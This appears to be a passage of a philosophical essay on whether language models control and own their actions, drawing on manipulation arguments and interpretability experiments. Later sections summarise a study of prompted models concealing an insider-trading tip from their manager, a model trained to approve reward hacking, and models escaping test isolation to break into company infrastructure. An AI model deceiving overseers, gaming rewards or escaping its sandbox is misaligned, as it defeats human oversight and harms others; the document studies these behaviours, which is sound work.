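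Her second reason is that people can't be wrong about *who* is in the state they introspect. I may mistake anger for hunger, but I can't notice hunger by introspection and wonder whether it is someone else's. A model judging text it takes to be its own can make this mistake, since the text could be another system's. In the test with "bread", the model claimed a word that somebody else had written.

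This is a good reason not to call the ability introspection, but control over an act doesn't require the same guarantee. A learner in a car with two sets of pedals may be unsure whether she or the instructor braked, but she still controls the car when she is the one pressing the pedal.

Zakharova's third reason is that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. Lindsey partly allows for this by requiring that a report come from the model's representation of its own state, and not just from an impulse to say the word, but he acknowledges that his experiments don't show such representations directly. If Zakharova is right, the experiments have found self-monitoring. Self-monitoring may be enough for control, because a dog waiting for its chance to steal a sandwich seems to have a plan, whether or not it can introspect on it.

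### What it takes to own an output

Keshet denies that transformers can take their acts as their own, and ties this to being able to acknowledge or disown a commitment. The results count against the part of this claim that concerns what models can do. Some models can disown words that somebody else put in their turn, and whether they do depends on their internal states before the words appeared. A transformer's design doesn't rule out this ability, though it is unreliable and most of the tests involve single words or short openings.

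The results also weaken his argument that models learn only from human text. The base models fit that description and show almost no difference between their own text and other models'. Post-trained models show a difference, and in OLMo 3 it appeared after a stage that used example answers rather than the model's own. His point about sampling holds for individual tokens, but if the topic of an answer is nearly settled before the first token is sampled, sampling mostly affects the wording.

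A record of what the model was about to say also provides the kind of evidence that Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition requires for an agent to see itself as the source of its behaviour. None of these experiments tested the rest of the condition, which concerns gratitude and resentment.

The experiments don't address Keshet's claims that nothing in a model means anything to the model and that it can't understand itself as bound by what it says. A bank's software can flag a payment that doesn't fit a customer's habits, but nobody thinks it feels responsible for the payments it lets through. A model that disowns "bread" could be running a similar check on its own words. It is also unclear whose words they would be, since Llama 3.1 70B's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default assistant, and higher when it did both as another character.

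## Whether control belongs to the developer, the model or the character it plays

Suppose an assistant deletes a folder because it planned to. It may have formed that plan only because its developer rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly. Some people would then say that the developer controlled the deletion, or at least that the assistant didn't. Philosophers have long argued about people who were shaped by others in this way. The debate is usually about whether such people are morally responsible, but many philosophers think the answer depends on whether the shaping took away their control.

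### Professor Plum and the goddess

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom defends an argument built on four stories in which Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In all four, earlier causes make Plum's decision inevitable.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about White. It makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been, and they know he will decide to kill.
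2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to kill White many years later.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Plum endorses his desire to kill White, doesn't find it irresistible, and would have held back if some of his reasons had been different. Yet most readers judge that he isn't responsible in the first story. Pereboom argues that no difference between one story and the next is enough to make him responsible, so nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame.

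To show that the button doesn't simply overpower Plum, Pereboom adds that the neuroscientists give him exactly 15 units of selfishness, the least that will make him kill White. If Plum had just heard about a large pay rise, it would have taken 16. A pay rise isn't a reason to spare anyone, so this shows that Plum could have resisted, not that he was weighing reasons. But Pereboom also stipulates that other reasons would have stopped him.

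Alfred Mele's zygote argument moves the interference back to before birth. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of her deterministic universe, so she assembles a zygote that she knows will grow into Ernie, a self-controlled adult who will think carefully, judge that a certain act is best, and bring about the event. The argument has three steps:

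1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie isn't free or responsible.
2. Ernie's origin doesn't differ in any way that matters from the origin of anyone else in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Developers resemble the programmers in Plum's second story more than they resemble Diana, because they shape a model before it starts work and can't foresee each of its acts. Lindsey came closer to Plum's first story when he injected the concept of bread into a model's activity while it read a sentence. Unlike the button in that story, a system prompt can give the model a reason to weigh, such as the client being in a hurry.

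### Is the manipulated agent in control after all?

Compatibilists can give a hard-line reply and accept that Plum or Ernie is responsible, or give a soft-line reply and argue that he isn't, because manipulation differs from ordinary causes in some way that matters.

The thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* quotes Frankfurt as saying that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts." On this view, a model that identified with its goals could control what it does, regardless of how it acquired them.

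Fischer takes the soft line on Plum's first story and the hard line on the second, because the button produces a decision through a mechanism that isn't Plum's, while the early programming gives him mechanisms that are his own. Fischer also denies that a creator's plans matter. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines that Ernie's human parents conceived him wanting him to do a specific thing thirty years later, and says this doesn't affect whether Ernie is responsible for doing it. That seems right about wishes, since a developer's hope that its assistant will be careful with folders doesn't make the assistant's care an act of the developer.

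Pereboom replies that Fischer can't treat the first two stories differently. A bad smell makes people judge others more harshly, and bad news makes them behave worse, but we still consider their reasoning their own. If the button affects Plum's reasoning as a bad smell would, he owns that reasoning in the first story too.

*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) gives a different soft-line reply, arguing that direct manipulation takes away intentional agency itself. This reply would fit a case in which an experimenter forced the delete command by editing the model's activity at the last moment. It is less plausible when a small change tips an otherwise normal process, which is how Pereboom describes the button.

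### Seeing oneself as the source

Fischer's distinction relies on the ownership condition in his account with Ravizza, which requires the agent to have come to see itself, on appropriate evidence, as the source of its behaviour and as a fair target for gratitude and resentment. A child might learn that its choices make a difference by dropping cups and watching them break, and might learn that it is a fair target from how people react. The condition therefore concerns the agent's past as well as its present state. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer favours a positive historical condition, which requires the agent to have gone through a process of the right kind. A negative condition requires only that certain things, such as brainwashing, never happened. An exact copy of Nadia that appeared a minute ago would meet many negative conditions but fail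 a positive one.

A coding agent has some evidence that it is the source of what happens, since it runs a command and then reads the result. Some models can also use their earlier internal states to tell whether they produced a word. Good evidence that an agent is a fair target for resentment is harder to identify. Post-training could teach a model to write "that was my mistake" after every deletion, including those caused by a fault in the surrounding software. To check whether evidence supports what the model says about itself, an experimenter could let it delete one folder, have the software insert the command that deletes another, and give it the logs. The model should take responsibility for only the first deletion.

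Passing that test wouldn't be enough for Pereboom, who points out that someone could manipulate an agent into meeting the ownership condition. Fischer and Ravizza accept that this is possible, and Fischer agrees that the account of ownership needs more work.

Endorsement has the same weakness. A developer could describe the values it wants, train a model on the description, and get a model that calls those values its own. Suppose it trained one copy to put caution first and another to put speed first. If both copies endorsed their values equally warmly, their endorsement would be no evidence that either set of values was right. Frankfurt could still say that each copy acts on values it identifies with.

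A model's endorsement of its values would be more informative if the model could also reject them. For example, if a developer trained a model to endorse ten values, and the model rejected one after thinking about it, gave a good reason and then acted differently, its endorsement of the other nine would count for more. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, found no existing work that tested whether AI systems can reflect on their own goals and change them. Ward also left open whether reasoning within a conversation would be enough for this, or whether the system would have to keep learning.

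### The philosopher, the mercenary and the robot

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a robot's history would undermine its responsibility whatever its abilities. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the robot is conscious, has emotions and can criticise its own values. They borrow another of Mele's examples, in which Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has many other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new life. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they are psychologically alike in every way that matters.

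The argument about robots goes roughly like this:

1. An agent doesn't hold a value authentically if something else imposed it and the agent can't get rid of it.
2. A robot needs at least one engineered motive, such as a reward function to maximise, or it will do nothing, not even learn.
3. The robot can't get rid of that motive.
4. So the robot doesn't act autonomously when it acts on that motive, and this undermines its responsibility.

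Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell such a story about a robot.

The second step doesn't fit language models well. Training software uses the reward function to adjust the weights, but a deployed model doesn't need to contain or use that function. As Ward notes, a system trained by reinforcement learning may not adopt the reward function as its goal. Hakli and Mäkelä could say instead that training leaves *some* motive in the weights that the model can't remove. That is plausible while the weights are fixed, though a system that could retrain itself might be able to remove it.

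A more serious problem is that the first step seems to apply to people too. Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in saying that the source of an imposed motive needn't be an agent. But nobody chooses to feel hunger or can get rid of it for good, and people don't lack autonomy whenever they eat.

*Artificial Moral Agency* objects that Hakli and Mäkelä answer the wrong criticism. They explain that their argument doesn't depend on determinism, but critics such as Frankfurt and Fischer already accept that determined agents can be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä need to show how designing an agent differs from raising one. Mele himself has suggested that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free. The dean overrode values that Beth already had, whereas Ernie had no values for Diana to override when she created him.

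This distinction separates two kinds of training for language models. If a pretrained model has no particular goals, its first post-training is more like Diana's work than the dean's. Retraining an assistant that already has stable values, without giving it any reason to change them, is more like what the dean did to Beth. Two assistants with identical weights could therefore have different standing because one of them previously had other values. This result is strange for someone who cares only whether the deletion depended on the assistant's own goals and beliefs.

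### Whose choice made the difference?

The thesis looks for the missing difference in a proposal by the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. They define the "causal source" of an act as the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable causal connection to it. Normally that is the agent's own reasoning, but for a manipulated agent it is the manipulator's intention. In one objection, Hannah Tierney and David Glick imagine a crash involving a distracted driver and a pothole. The pothole might count as the causal source, but the driver is surely still responsible.

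*Artificial Moral Agency* proposes that an agent loses autonomy over an act only if another agent's action is the causal source of that act. Children mostly keep their autonomy, because their parents' choice to have them is only weakly connected to what they later do. The thesis concludes that current AI systems lack autonomy because their designers' choices explain what they do, but that a system produced by artificial evolution might have it.

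An invented example shows how hard this test is to apply. Suppose a developer can reward either caution or speed, and an assistant then deletes a folder with these probabilities:

| The developer rewarded | If the assistant concludes that the backup failed | If it concludes that the backup worked |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 5% | 90% |
| Speed | 25% | 95% |

The assistant's conclusion changes the chance of deletion by 85 or 70 percentage points, and the developer's choice changes it by 20 or 5. On these figures, the assistant's conclusion is the causal source. But the developer could also have trained the assistant never to delete anything. Compared with that option, rewarding speed raises the chance of deletion by up to 95 points, which makes the developer look like the source. The result depends on which alternatives we count. The same is true when we ask whether parents are the source of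 their child's actions, because they could have raised the child very differently.

The restriction to agents also has an odd consequence. Mele imagines an electrical field that changes somebody just as the brainwashers changed Beth, and he thinks that person's autonomy would suffer equally. The thesis holds that it wouldn't. By the same reasoning, a reckless assistant would lack autonomy if an engineer had made it reckless, but might have it if a random hardware fault had. Whether the cause was an engineer or a fault matters a great deal when we decide whom else to blame, but it is much less clear that it changes how far the assistant controls what it deletes.

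### Training compared with upbringing

The differences between training and upbringing are easier to see one at a time.

| | Upbringing | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | Parents, teachers, friends and the child, who often disagree | Mostly one company, though the pretraining text comes from a great many people |
| How precise it is | Parents control few of the child's experiences | The company can score every answer, but the results still surprise it |
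| Whether anyone can repeat or reverse it | Nobody can | The company can go back to a saved copy and try again |
| Whether the subject can resist or revise it | A child can argue, leave home and change their mind later | A model's answers affect what it learns, but it can't leave, and its weights stay fixed once training ends |

Precision separates the two less than one might expect. Jose and Stastny trained a model to approve of reward hacking, hoping this would make it behave better after it learned to cheat, but it behaved worse. A developer who tries to produce caution and gets recklessness may be negligent, but isn't steering the model the way Diana steers Ernie.

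A developer can make up for much of this by repeating training. Suppose that one training run in five produces an assistant that never questions a delete command. A developer who wants that trait doesn't need to know how to produce it. With ten runs, the chance of getting at least one such assistant is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, and the developer can test all ten and release the one it prefers, whereas parents with one child would have to accept whatever they got. The developer can get much the same result by testing and discarding as Diana gets through perfect foresight.

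The last row of the table matters most for whether a model's values are its own. The mercenary could become a peace activist because nobody controlled what he read or whom he met after he left home. A deployed model may reach a similar conclusion in one conversation, but the next conversation starts from the old weights unless somebody saves the result. Somebody raised in a cult that controlled all their reading would be in a similar position, and the thesis counts indoctrination from birth as something that can take away a person's autonomy.

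### An objective from the prompt

Whoever writes the prompt can give a model an objective, as its developer can. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) studied this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt cast the model as Alpha, a trading system that had received a secret tip about a merger and bought shares. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked questions such as whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Before the model generated any tokens in reply, Shkolnikov measured its preference for concealment as the probability of the concealing answer divided by the combined probability of both answers. If "No" had a probability of 30% and "Yes" 20%, the preference would be 60%.

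| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Amy doesn't already know about the tip | +33 points | +13 |
| Alpha's objective is to maximise returns, and concealment protects the gains | +12 | +9 |
| Alpha has the same objective, but concealment forfeits the gains | +3 | +4 |
| The prompt adds a concealment tactic to an objective of protecting the gains | +48 | +24 |

The first row is evidence that the models' answers depended on whether concealment could mislead anyone, although the effect was much smaller when the question was worded negatively. In the next two rows, the objective of maximising returns increased concealment whether or not concealment cost money. An agent that really wanted to maximise returns should conceal less when concealment costs it money, so perhaps the models were imitating a ruthless trader instead of pursuing a trader's goal. Shkolnikov calls this comparison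 exploratory, because checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably understood the payoff rule.

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and argues that experiments like these can't establish it. If the prompt supplies an objective and the model acts on it, the prompt explains the behaviour, so the result isn't evidence that the model has a further objective of its own. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that solves this identification problem for deception.

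He counts training as an external source as well. If that alone stops an objective from being the model's own, no experiment on any trained model could ever succeed, and, as with Dai's argument about derivative purposes, people would fail too. It is more useful to ask first whether an objective comes from the prompt or the weights, which an experiment can test. Suppose the assistant seems to want to protect the only copy of anybody's work:

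1. The experimenter removes every mention of that objective from the prompt and varies the task, the persona and the surrounding software.
2. They add a conflicting objective, such as a reward for emptying the disk quickly.
3. They check whether the assistant still protects only copies, even when this costs it the reward, and in situations unlike its training.
4. They look for an internal state that represents the objective and change it. The protection should stop, while the assistant's other abilities remain.

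The fourth step matters because persistence alone is weak evidence of an objective. Shkolnikov points out that a model with no objective will keep producing text until it draws a token that ends the answer. If all four steps came out as predicted, the objective would belong to the model and not just to the prompt. The developer might have put it there on purpose, but it needn't belong to the model any less for that reason.

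A model may also control how it pursues an objective that someone else gave it. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into infrastructure belonging to the company Hugging Face. Shkolnikov argues that this was strong evidence of capability but not of malicious agency, because the task prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept calling the models until an external condition was met. Even so, the models may have controlled how they broke in, as a hired burglar can choose how to enter a house that someone else picked.

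### Two conversations about one folder

"The model" could mean several things here. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates for what holds a belief, citing work by Chalmers, by Goldstein and Lederman, and by Beckmann and Butlin. The candidates are the base model (essentially the weights), an instance (the weights together with one particular context), and the model while it inhabits a persona.

Suppose two instances of the same assistant, with the same weights and persona, are working in Nadia's office. The first has read last night's log, which shows that the backup failed, and refuses to delete the folder. The second has seen only an older log, which shows a successful backup, and deletes the folder.

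If the weights are the agent, one agent both refused to delete the folder and deleted it. The weights explain why each instance responded to its log as it did, but not why the two acts differed. They are more like Nadia's character than like Nadia on a particular morning. The first instance had no control over the deletion. The second fits List's condition better than the weights do, because it contained the state that represented the folder as backed up, and without that state it would presumably have left the folder alone.

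But an instance may last only a few minutes, so it has little time to develop the view of itself that Fischer and Ravizza require, unless it can inherit that view from the weights. Blaming it after the conversation has ended would achieve nothing. To prevent another deletion, the developer has to change the weights, the software or what the next instance reads.

The persona seems to be the least stable candidate. If "the assistant" is one agent across both conversations, it is like a person who tells two colleagues opposite things, but it can't notice the contradiction unless the conversations share a memory. A persona would deserve separate treatment if changing it, with the log held fixed, reliably changed what happened to the folder. Llama's uncertainty about its own text varied with the character it was playing, so personas make some difference inside a model. In another exploratory test,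 Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha was fictional and that they would receive their own score. The models' own score shifted their answers by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, and Alpha's gains by 1 and 3. The comparison is rough because the stakes weren't equal, but neither the character's interests nor the model's fully determined the answer.

Smolin and Wilder suggest measuring how far the candidates agree. If nearly all instances of a model give a patient the same probability of disease, it is simplest to say that the model has that belief. When separate pieces of reasoning lead to different probabilities, as they often did in their experiment, it is more accurate to attribute the belief to the instance. Ward raises a harder case, in which somebody trains one copy of the weights slightly further, and doubts that there is always a definite answer to whether the copies are one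 person or two.

Two instances of a model aren't always distinct. Shkolnikov asked models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. Once sampling had put a choice into the text, the model stuck to it about 99% of the time.

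Suppose both instances in Nadia's office had read identical logs, and only the random draw had made one refuse and the other comply. Each might act on its answer sensibly and explain it, but neither would have controlled that difference.
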